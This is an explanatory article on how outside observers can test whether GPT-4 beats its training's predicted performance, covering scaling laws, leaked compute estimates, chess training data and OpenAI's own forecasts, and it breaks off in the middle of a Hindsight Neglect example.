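# Does GPT-4 do better than its training would predict? How outside observers test such claims

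## The claim about GPT-4 and the terms needed to test it

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. OpenAI released it in March 2023 after training it mainly to predict the next piece of text in a document. It scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated US bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. Results like this led many people to think that GPT-4 does better than its training would predict. To test that claim, outside observers first have to work out what the training would have predicted, and OpenAI published little of the information they need.

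### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. OpenAI outlined the training but declined to give more detail, citing competition and safety. In *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* (Kahn, 2023), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave competition as the main reason. He expected safety to become a stronger reason for secrecy as models grew more capable.

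| | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer; takes text and images, produces text | Number of parameters and all other detail |
| Data | Public and licensed material, nearly all from before the end of September 2021; includes part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school maths problems | Amount of data, and how OpenAI assembled it |
| Compute | Ratios only: smaller test models used as little as 1/10,000 of GPT-4's | The actual amount, and the hardware |
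| First stage of training | Predicting the next token | Further detail of the method |
| Later training | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, over about six months | Further detail of the method |

### The basic terms

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, either a word or a piece of a word. "Unpredictable" might become three tokens: "un", "predict" and "able". *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that a collection of web pages prepared for training contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

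Pre-training is the first and largest stage. At each point in a vast body of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Loss measures how bad the predictions were. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. In the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Developers report the average loss over many tokens, and lower is better.

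Post-training is whatever the developer does after pre-training to shape the model's behaviour. A pre-trained model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers that are likely to be rated well. The effect on test scores varies. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exam questions and found that it did equally well on average before and after RLHF. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before RLHF and much better afterwards. A forecast based on pre-training alone would have missed most of that lead because it left out RLHF.

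Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to process and four more to calculate the parameter's adjustment. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI has not disclosed either number for GPT-4, so outsiders have had to estimate its training compute in other ways. A model's training recipe consists of its architecture, size, data, compute, training objective and post-training.

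A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the benchmark that matters most here. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. One maths question is how many numbers there are from 25 to 100, with 75, 76, 22 and 23 as the options. Random guessing would get about 25% of the questions right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly from educated guesses. Students collected the questions from free online sources, so later models may well have been trained on some of the same pages.

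A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or a test score, to compute, model size or data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form for loss:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + AC^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the compute (or the size, or the data), $L_{\infty}$ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, $A$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without the floor. In their fit, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and ten times the compute, used efficiently, multiplies it by about 0.89. "Law" is too strong a word for this relationship, since the slope can differ from one range of models to another.

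### Scoring above the curve

People who say that GPT-4 exceeds its training may mean one of three things. The most modest is that GPT-4 scores above a curve fitted to earlier models' scores.

A score supports the claim if it is higher than the curve predicts for a model with GPT-4's training recipe, and the difference is larger than the curve's usual error. A score within that error counts against the claim, as does a difference that disappears once someone removes leaked test questions or corrects a wrong guess about the training.

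A model that beats a scaling curve's forecast on a task has not shown much if the curve has never forecast that task well. Curves for loss have a good record, but *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes their extension to task scores as much noisier and less reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) concludes that investigators must show predictable scaling on a given task before they rely on it.

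### Having abilities that nobody could extrapolate

A stronger claim is that GPT-4 has abilities that smaller models lacked and that nobody could have predicted from them. Such abilities are usually called emergent. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Three-digit addition is a standard example. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got these sums right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80% right.

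To support the claim, a tester would need to show that smaller models score at chance even when given credit for partial progress, and that GPT-4 then makes a jump that forecasters missed. Steady improvement under a finer scoring rule, or on a test with enough questions to detect rare successes, would count against the claim. So would a single correct forecast made in advance, though only for the ability it predicted. Missed forecasts are weaker evidence, since they show only that the methods people tried did not work. OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's results on some coding problems from much smaller models, so the claim cannot hold for everything GPT-4 does.

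Testing whether GPT-4 does better than its training would predict requires scores from a series of smaller models trained in the same way, in addition to GPT-4's own score. OpenAI had such a series, but outside testers mostly have to rely on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and other companies' models.

### Doing what a next-token predictor should not be able to do

The boldest claim is that GPT-4 does things that training on next-token prediction should make impossible. Unlike the other two claims, it depends on an argument, made beforehand, about what such training cannot produce.

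Arguments of that kind have a poor record. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3, given one worked example, scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a benchmark of word meaning. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or its objective of predicting text from left to right, and proposed a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute. This refuted the guess about the limits of the training objective, but it didn't show a model exceeding those limits.

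GPT-4's training also gives a general reason to doubt the claim. OpenAI says that the training text included correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, and both weak and strong reasoning. A model that can work out the answer to a problem will predict the next token of a correct solution better than one that cannot, so the training favours that ability. GPT-4 as released was also trained with RLHF, so next-token prediction was only part of its training.

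Breaking a stated theoretical limit would be good evidence for the claim. Wei and colleagues mention one possible limit, that the number of layers a network needs for a task may grow at least in proportion to the number of sequential computing steps the task takes. If a model with too few layers reliably solved such tasks without writing out intermediate steps, something would be wrong with the theory. Nobody outside OpenAI can run that test on GPT-4, because the number of layers is secret.

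Some people instead object that a next-token predictor should not be able to understand anything. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes emergent capability from emergent intelligence and credits language models with, at best, emergent capability. Exam scores are evidence of capability, which even a pocket calculator has, so a gap between GPT-4's actual and predicted MMLU scores will not settle the argument about intelligence.

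### Who holds what

OpenAI says GPT-4 was partly predictable. It forecast the model's final loss and some coding results in advance, but conceded that certain capabilities remain hard to predict. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a Microsoft Research team that tried an early version found it unexpectedly general, handling new and difficult tasks across many fields. Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, hold that specific abilities can appear abruptly while overall performance improves smoothly, which makes those abilities harder to predict than overall performance.

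Two other objections concern the measurements. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attribute apparent jumps in ability to the scoring rule, because an all-or-nothing measure can make steady progress look sudden. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) argues that as long as training data stays hidden, nobody can tell whether a model is answering a test question with a skill it has learned or from memory.

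These views are more compatible than they sound. OpenAI agrees with Ganguli and colleagues that loss is predictable and that some abilities are not. Leaked questions could inflate scores on one benchmark while a harsh scoring rule exaggerates a jump on another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### The residual

What a claim of surprise is really about is the residual:

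$$\text{residual} = \text{actual score} - \text{predicted score}$$

A residual is measured in the units of the test, so a residual on MMLU is in percentage points. It is easy to confuse with an improvement, which is the new model's score minus the old model's.

On MMLU, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The improvement of 16.4 points is far too big to be luck, because with 14,079 questions in the test set, the standard error of a score near 86% is only about 0.3 of a point. But the two scores alone don't show the size of the residual, which depends on the forecast for GPT-4. If a sound forecast had been 85%, the residual would be 1.4 points. With a forecast of 75% it would be 11.4 points, and with a forecast of 90% GPT-4 would have scored 3.6 points below what its training predicted.

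*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists earlier scores on the same benchmark of 43.9% for GPT-3, 60.0% for DeepMind's Gopher and 67.6% for Chinchilla, DeepMind's next model. Gopher beat GPT-3 by 16.1 points, almost the same as GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 step looks larger when measured by wrong answers, because GPT-4 cut GPT-3.5's by more than half (from 30.0% to 13.6%), while Gopher cut GPT-3's by less than a third.

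Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training tokens, and scored 7.6 points higher. A forecast from compute alone would have been 7.6 points too low. A forecaster who also knew the token count, and knew from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments that large models of the time were trained on too little data for their size, would have expected some gain. A residual can therefore reflect a tester's ignorance of how the model was trained as easily as anything remarkable in the model.

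The result also depends on whose prediction GPT-4 is compared with. Hoffmann and colleagues report that 73 competitive forecasters had, on average, expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%. GPT-4 beat that by 23 points, three months early. The forecasters were too cautious, but they were predicting the progress of the whole field, and Chinchilla had already passed their figure in 2022. An outsider who instead started from scaling laws concluded in *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* that the forecasts of GPT-4's loss and some of its capabilities had been fairly accurate.

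### The order of a test

Either the actual score or the predicted score can be wrong. It is safest to settle the predicted score first, before anyone is tempted to adjust it to fit the actual one.

1. Reconstruct the training recipe as far as the public evidence allows, above all the training compute.
2. Derive an expected score with a margin of error, beginning with the forecasts that OpenAI made before GPT-4 was finished and then adding forecasts from outside.
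3. Choose a fair measure. Where the scoring is all-or-nothing, look for one that gives partial credit, and compute the predicted and actual scores in the same way.
4. Check for contamination, meaning test questions or answers in the training data.
5. Try altered and newly written tasks, which a model cannot have memorised.
6. Hold elicitation constant: the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. The model version and the comparison group need the same care, because a percentile depends on who else sat the exam.
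7. Interpret whatever gap remains. It may come from a wrong guess about the recipe, from a real improvement in training methods, or from an ability that the curve failed to anticipate. For later models the comparison is often with a trend in a capability index, a single number computed from a model's scores on many benchmarks.

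## Working out how an undisclosed model was trained

Any forecast of GPT-4's scores has to start from its training compute, which OpenAI withheld. Outsiders can estimate it from the training hardware, or from the model's size and the amount of text it processed. OpenAI never published those numbers either, so both methods depend on leaks.

### Estimating compute from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

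$$\text{compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, since chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. *Estimation*, a guide the research institute Epoch AI uses to fill gaps in its database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs. Its worked example is ImageGPT, which OpenAI trained for the equivalent of 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that speed by 30% utilisation, 2,500 days and 86,400 seconds per day gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

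For GPT-4, LMU Munich's *Leaked Details on GPT-4* gives about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. The A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format, according to *GPT-4 Predictions*. Another summary of the leak puts utilisation at 32% to 36%, and blames the low figure partly on failures that forced engineers to restart from saved copies of the model. With the middle of each range, the sum is:

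$$25{,}000 \times (312 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.34 \times (95 \times 86{,}400) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is about 70 times the training compute of GPT-3.

### Estimating compute from the model's size

The other method uses the formula from Kaplan and colleagues, which calculates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarises the leaked figures as about 1.8 trillion parameters and about 13 trillion tokens. With these figures, the formula gives 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than six times the hardware estimate.

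The discrepancy comes from GPT-4's reported design, a mixture of experts. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small gating network chooses which of them process each token. The formula counts six operations per parameter for each token, but the experts that aren't chosen perform none, so it should include only the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token.

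According to the leak, GPT-4 has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and uses two at a time. Two experts make 222 billion parameters. LMU Munich's summary gives about 280 billion active parameters in all, which leaves nearly 60 billion in parts of the network that every token passes through. The corrected sum is:

$$6 \times (280 \times 10^{9}) \times (13 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

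OpenAI reportedly trained on some of the text more than once, so the 13 trillion tokens include repeats, and the amount of distinct text was smaller. The formula should count the repeats, because a repeated token takes as much computation to process as a new one.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to build the model this way. Patel and Wong (2023) point out in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that a dense model has to load every parameter from memory for each token it generates. By their calculation, a dense model with a trillion parameters could not generate 33 tokens per second, enough to keep up with the fastest readers, even on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips.

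### How far to trust the GPT-4 figure

The two methods give the same number, but their agreement is less reassuring than it would normally be because both take their inputs from one report. Patel and Wong wrote it for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis in July 2023, and it then leaked onto Twitter and Pastebin. They say they gathered their information from many sources, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. The figures for chip count, training time, parameters and tokens are consistent with one another, as true figures would be, but they would also be consistent if somebody had calculated some of them from the others.

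An earlier rumour was of a different design. In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. The total of 1.76 trillion is almost the same as in the later leak, but the compute is different. If that model also used two experts at a time, it would have at least 440 billion active parameters. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the programming library PyTorch, wrote that he might have heard the same thing, and guessed that such information gets passed around. That makes it hard to know how many separate sources there were.

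| Assumptions | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Hardware: 90 days at 32% utilisation | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware: 100 days at 36% utilisation | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware: 95 days at 50% utilisation | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Model size: 280 billion active parameters, 13 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Model size: 440 billion active parameters, 13 trillion tokens | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Model size: all 1.8 trillion parameters (a mistake) | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

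According to the leak, OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-4 on about 2 trillion more tokens for image input. With 280 billion active parameters, that would add about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 15%, to the training compute.

Epoch AI estimates from hardware and training time that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and labels the estimate "low-precision". Its guide to estimation instead uses GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" entry, the least certain grade, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that grade extends by a factor of 31 in each direction, which for GPT-4's compute would mean a range from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The low end is only about twice GPT-3's compute. But the grade describes whichever of a model's compute, parameters and data is least certain, so the uncertainty about compute alone may be smaller.

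If the leak is broadly right, the true figure is probably between 1.5 and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The error could be much larger if the leak is wrong, and later work has done little to settle the matter. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), an Epoch AI analysis, still uses the leak's range of 90 to 100 days for training time. Estimates made without the leak could be far off. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* reviews the forecasts of an outsider who had expected 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of Epoch AI's figure, partly because he or she assumed too few chips. An error that large in the compute estimate also affects any score predicted from it.

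### Compute figures that come from test scores

For many later closed models, outsiders know neither the chip count nor the parameter count, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score and takes the median across benchmarks. Its figures for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro come from this procedure.

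These figures are reasonable guesses about compute, but they are useless for testing whether a model does better than its compute predicts. Suppose $f$ is the fitted curve and $s$ is the model's score on a benchmark. The estimated compute is

$$\hat{C} = f^{-1}(s)$$

and the score that the curve predicts from that compute is

$$f(\hat{C}) = f(f^{-1}(s)) = s$$

If a model's training compute is estimated from its benchmark score and then used to predict that same score, the prediction equals the actual score, and the residual is zero whatever the model is like. Using the median estimate from several benchmarks leaves some residuals above zero, but about as many below, again whatever the model is like. If the developer had found a remarkable new training method, its effect would appear in the estimate as extra compute.

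Epoch AI itself warns against this use, and its database has a field for the estimation method so that users can filter such figures out. GPT-4's figure would remain, because it is based on hardware and training time. The figure for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra is only partly free of the problem, because it combines hardware details with benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives no number for GPT-4.1 but infers that its training compute was above 10²⁵ FLOP, partly because the model outperformed GPT-4.5.

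The same problem affects a European law. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official online text as it stood in July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about twice that. The rule relies on compute to indicate capability. In recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the legislators ask for thresholds that strongly predict what a model can do. In later guidelines, however, the European Commission called training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports.

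Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, go further and say the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They point to models that do much of their computation while answering, and to training on text written by other models. They recommend using a compute threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, but advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability over the years. Figures like the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet can't be used to check the law's assumption, because Epoch AI's list places that model above the threshold on the basis of its high scores.

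### Chess and the missing information about data

A compute estimate doesn't cover what the training text contained. In September 2023, not knowing this made one OpenAI model seem harder to explain than it was.

Within days of the release of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 tuned to follow instructions, people found that it could play chess at about 1800 on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess strength. That is well above the average player on the chess site Lichess. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, describes connecting the model to Lichess through a small program that gave it the moves so far in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the usual text format for chess games, and took its continuation as the next move. The model made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand, and it played well even in positions that, according to Carlini, had never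 occurred online. Carlini wrote that readers should be very surprised, because nobody had designed the model to play chess or told it the rules.

Three months later, OpenAI researchers published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), which studied whether a weak model can usefully supervise a stronger one and included chess puzzles among its test tasks. An appendix mentions that GPT-4's pre-training data included chess games in PGN format, limited to games between players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI's technical report had disclosed that GPT-4 trained on some school maths problems, but it had not mentioned chess.

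Anyone who had known about the games would have expected a model trained on them to play reasonable chess, because predicting the next token in a game between strong players means predicting a strong player's move. Learning the rules from such data does not take a large model. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) reports that a 125-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned on a million chess examples, proposed legal moves almost every time in 10,000 tests. Playing well is harder than playing legally, but this finding explains part of what had looked so strange.

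The disclosure concerns GPT-4, but the model that surprised people belonged to the GPT-3.5 family. Burns and colleagues say that the models they studied share GPT-4's pre-training dataset, and that GPT-3.5 is not one of those models. OpenAI may well have used similar chess data for both, and some indirect evidence suggests that it did. *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* reports that when davinci-002, another OpenAI model, generated text without a prompt, 4% of the documents were chess games. For the smaller babbage-002, the figure was 1%. Chess games are short, so their share of training tokens would be lower, and OpenAI might have added the games during later fine-tuning.

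GPT-4's own chess is a bigger puzzle. In Carlini's experience GPT-4 could not finish a game without several illegal moves, though its training data contained the games. So the data cannot be the whole explanation. *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* covers a 2024 test in which the blogger dynomight played 13 language models against the chess program Stockfish on its easiest setting. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did far better than all the others. Dynomight offered four possible reasons:

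- large models can play chess after pre-training, but instruction tuning destroys the ability;
- GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct trained on more chess games than the others;
- some versions of the Transformer design suit chess better;
- different kinds of training data compete with each other.

Dynomight's later experiments suggested that the chat format was part of the problem. Willison (2024) reports in *21st November 2024* that play improved greatly when the prompt included three worked examples, and describes another technique, which was to make the model repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one. If that is right, some chat models could play better chess than they did with ordinary prompts. Willison added that no other company's models had yet shown any talent for chess, and thought the games OpenAI had selected were the reason.

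The disclosure also doesn't explain how a model gets from a collection of games to a good move in a new position. Carlini tested this with puzzles. For each position, a program found a second, legal but absurd sequence of moves that led to exactly the same board. The model solved only half as many puzzles when given the absurd history, whereas a conventional chess program would do equally well with either history. The strange moves may have led the model to imitate weak players, or it may have lost track of where the pieces were, but Carlini could not tell which.

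### Openly documented models as controls

The chess games were an undisclosed part of training that explained one skill. Patel and Wong did not think a larger secret, such as an undisclosed training method, explained GPT-4's general performance. In July 2023 they called GPT-4 impressive engineering but "not magic", and predicted that Google, Meta, Anthropic and several other companies would match it in the near term. Observers can check this view against later models with published training recipes, which show what known methods can do at a similar scale.

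Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters released in July 2024, is the closest match to GPT-4 in scale. Epoch AI calculates its training compute from its published size and data as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 1.8 times the estimate for GPT-4. Dividing that figure by six times the number of parameters gives about 15.6 trillion training tokens, a little more than the 13 trillion in the GPT-4 leak. The model is roughly as capable as the original GPT-4, so by 2024 a developer could reach GPT-4's level with a known design, a lot of text and a similar amount of compute.

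A single pair of models can mislead, so it helps to know how far documented models usually fall from a curve relating compute to benchmark scores. Epoch AI has data on this from testing its method for estimating compute from scores. For each model whose compute is known, it fitted the curve without that model, then estimated the model's compute from its benchmark scores alone. Comparing the estimate with the true compute is not circular, because the true compute is known independently.

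| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Compute estimated from scores (FLOP) | Estimated ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with the whole Llama 3 family left out | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

The last column gives the residual as a ratio of compute, so a value above 1 means that the model scored better than the curve would predict from its true compute. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, scored like a model with 4.6 times its compute. If DeepSeek had kept its training methods secret, people might have suspected an undisclosed technique there too. On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

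The two Llama rows differ only in which other models the curve was fitted to. Llama 3.1 405B falls below the curve when the fit includes smaller models from its family and above it when the fit excludes them. Whether a model counts as better or worse than expected can therefore depend on the choice of comparison models.

A rough calculation places GPT-4 on the same scale. If it scored the same as Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI's curves would imply training compute of between 2.6 and 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 1.2 to 2.2 times the hardware estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 would then be somewhat above the curve, but the gap would be ordinary for a documented model and no larger than the uncertainty in GPT-4's own compute. Its reported mixture-of-experts design might explain some of the gap, since such models tend to need less compute than dense ones for the same performance.

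### What later models can and cannot show

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, nearly two years before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. In between, developers learned a lot about training methods and data selection, so the same compute produced a more capable model in 2024. A 2022 model that matches a 2024 curve was probably better than the public training recipes of 2022 would have produced. The comparison therefore makes a permanent secret advantage unlikely, but OpenAI may have had a temporary lead.

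The size of that lead depends on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach a given performance with less compute. Epoch AI accounts for this progress when it estimates compute from scores. It fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it declined to apply them to the later Gemini 2.0 Pro because newer methods would make that model's compute look larger than it was.

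Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the post-training techniques behind reasoning models, which spread from about September 2024, cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten. In its example, a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched using the new techniques with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. It also describes one change in method, so it is not a yearly rate of progress.

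Other evidence is consistent with a large effect. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to the same Epoch AI analysis, and GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 while outperforming it on many useful tasks. If the factor of ten holds for GPT-4's kind of performance, a reasoning model could match GPT-4 with around 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training. Such a match would be weak evidence of how OpenAI reached that performance in 2022. The best controls for testing GPT-4 are models trained at about the same time, and comparisons with any later model must be adjusted for its date.

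Models trained since March 2023 may also have learned from text that GPT-4 wrote, either because developers chose to use it or because it had spread across the web. If GPT-4 did benefit from an undisclosed ingredient, some of that benefit could have passed to these models, and matching GPT-4's scores would no longer show that the published methods were enough. Training on another model's output also makes compute harder to compare. Epoch AI leaves open whether a large model's compute should count towards a smaller model trained on its output.

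Llama 3.1 405B's parameter and token counts are not enough to determine how much this matters for that model. The same counts for GPT-4 would not have revealed the chess games in its training data either. A stricter control would be a model whose developer publishes the training text, so outsiders can search it for GPT-4's answers and for any unusual collection of material. A model trained only on text from before March 2023 would also work, since GPT-4's public output did not yet exist.

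## What OpenAI predicted before GPT-4 was finished

OpenAI knew how GPT-4 was trained, and it used smaller models trained in the same way to forecast how GPT-4 would perform. A run of GPT-4's size costs too much to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI wanted methods that would behave predictably at every scale. Its technical report includes forecasts of GPT-4's loss and its success on coding problems, as well as a task on which GPT-4 reversed the trend among earlier models.

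### Loss on OpenAI's own code

OpenAI forecast how well GPT-4 would predict the text of the company's internal codebase, which was not in the training set. It fitted this formula to the smaller models:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

This is the general scaling law for loss in different notation, with $c$ as the floor and a negative exponent $b$.

OpenAI based its forecast on smaller models that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute is right, the largest of them used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of GPT-3's training compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and reports that it was highly accurate.

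GPT-4's loss is on the curve, so its residual is about zero. A model that did better than its training predicted would have a loss below the curve, so this is good evidence that GPT-4 did not do better, at least as measured by loss.

However, the curve comes from OpenAI's own models. If OpenAI had a secret improvement in its methods, the smaller models probably had it too, so the curve would already include its effect. GPT-4 could therefore match the forecast exactly and still be better than a model another company trained with the same compute. Loss on program code is also a poor predictor of performance on any particular exam.

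### Pass rates on coding problems

HumanEval is a benchmark in which the model writes short functions in the programming language Python. Its pass rate on a problem is the fraction of its attempts that work. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rates from models with at most 1/1,000 of its compute, using this formula:

$$-\mathrm{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

The left-hand side averages the logarithm of the model's pass rate on each problem in a set $P$ and reverses the sign. A model that always succeeds scores 0, and higher numbers are worse. The constants $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive, so the measure falls as compute grows.

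The following numbers are invented to show how the forecast works. Suppose the measure is 4.0 for a model with 10⁻⁵ of the final compute and 1.6 for a model with 10⁻³. Compute has grown by a factor of 100 while the measure has fallen by a factor of 2.5, which gives

$$k = \frac{\ln(4.0/1.6)}{\ln(100)} \approx 0.2$$

The final model has 1,000 times more compute than the second one, so the forecast is

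$$1.6 \times 1{,}000^{-0.2} \approx 0.40$$

Undoing the logarithm gives $e^{-0.40} \approx 0.67$, a geometric mean pass rate of about 67%. A geometric mean multiplies numbers instead of adding them, so weak results pull it down further. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 50% have an ordinary average of 70% and a geometric mean of 67%. (GPT-4's published HumanEval score also happens to be 67.0%, but that is a score on the whole benchmark and has no connection with this example.)

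In the invented example, the geometric mean pass rate goes from about 2% to 20% to 67%. The measure behind these pass rates follows a smooth curve, but someone who looked only at the pass rates might call the change a leap. The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the second measurement had been 1.5 instead of 1.6, the forecast would have been 71%, and if it had been 1.7, the forecast would have been 62%.

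OpenAI's forecast covered only part of the benchmark. The formula breaks down if a model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and split the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how the smaller models did. OpenAI suspects that the formula holds for every problem in the benchmark, but it could not check the hardest ones, where an unexpected new ability would be easiest to see.

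The published plot shows only one of the six groups, the third easiest. OpenAI says its forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate. The main exception it reports is the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. This miss, the clearest that OpenAI describes, counts against the idea that GPT-4 beat expectations.

Outsiders cannot rerun either fit because OpenAI has not released the smaller models. Its plots give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so nobody can place another company's model on the same axis. OpenAI registered the HumanEval forecasts before training finished, using only information from before training, but it published them together with the results. Readers have to take its word for the timing, and they can't tell whether it also made forecasts that failed.

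### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI gives a task called Hindsight Neglect as its example of a capability that is hard to predict. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks that show inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse on them than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of the contest's 99 entries won prizes.

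The task asks whether somebody was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. The right answer is that he made a bad decision, because on average the bet loses money:

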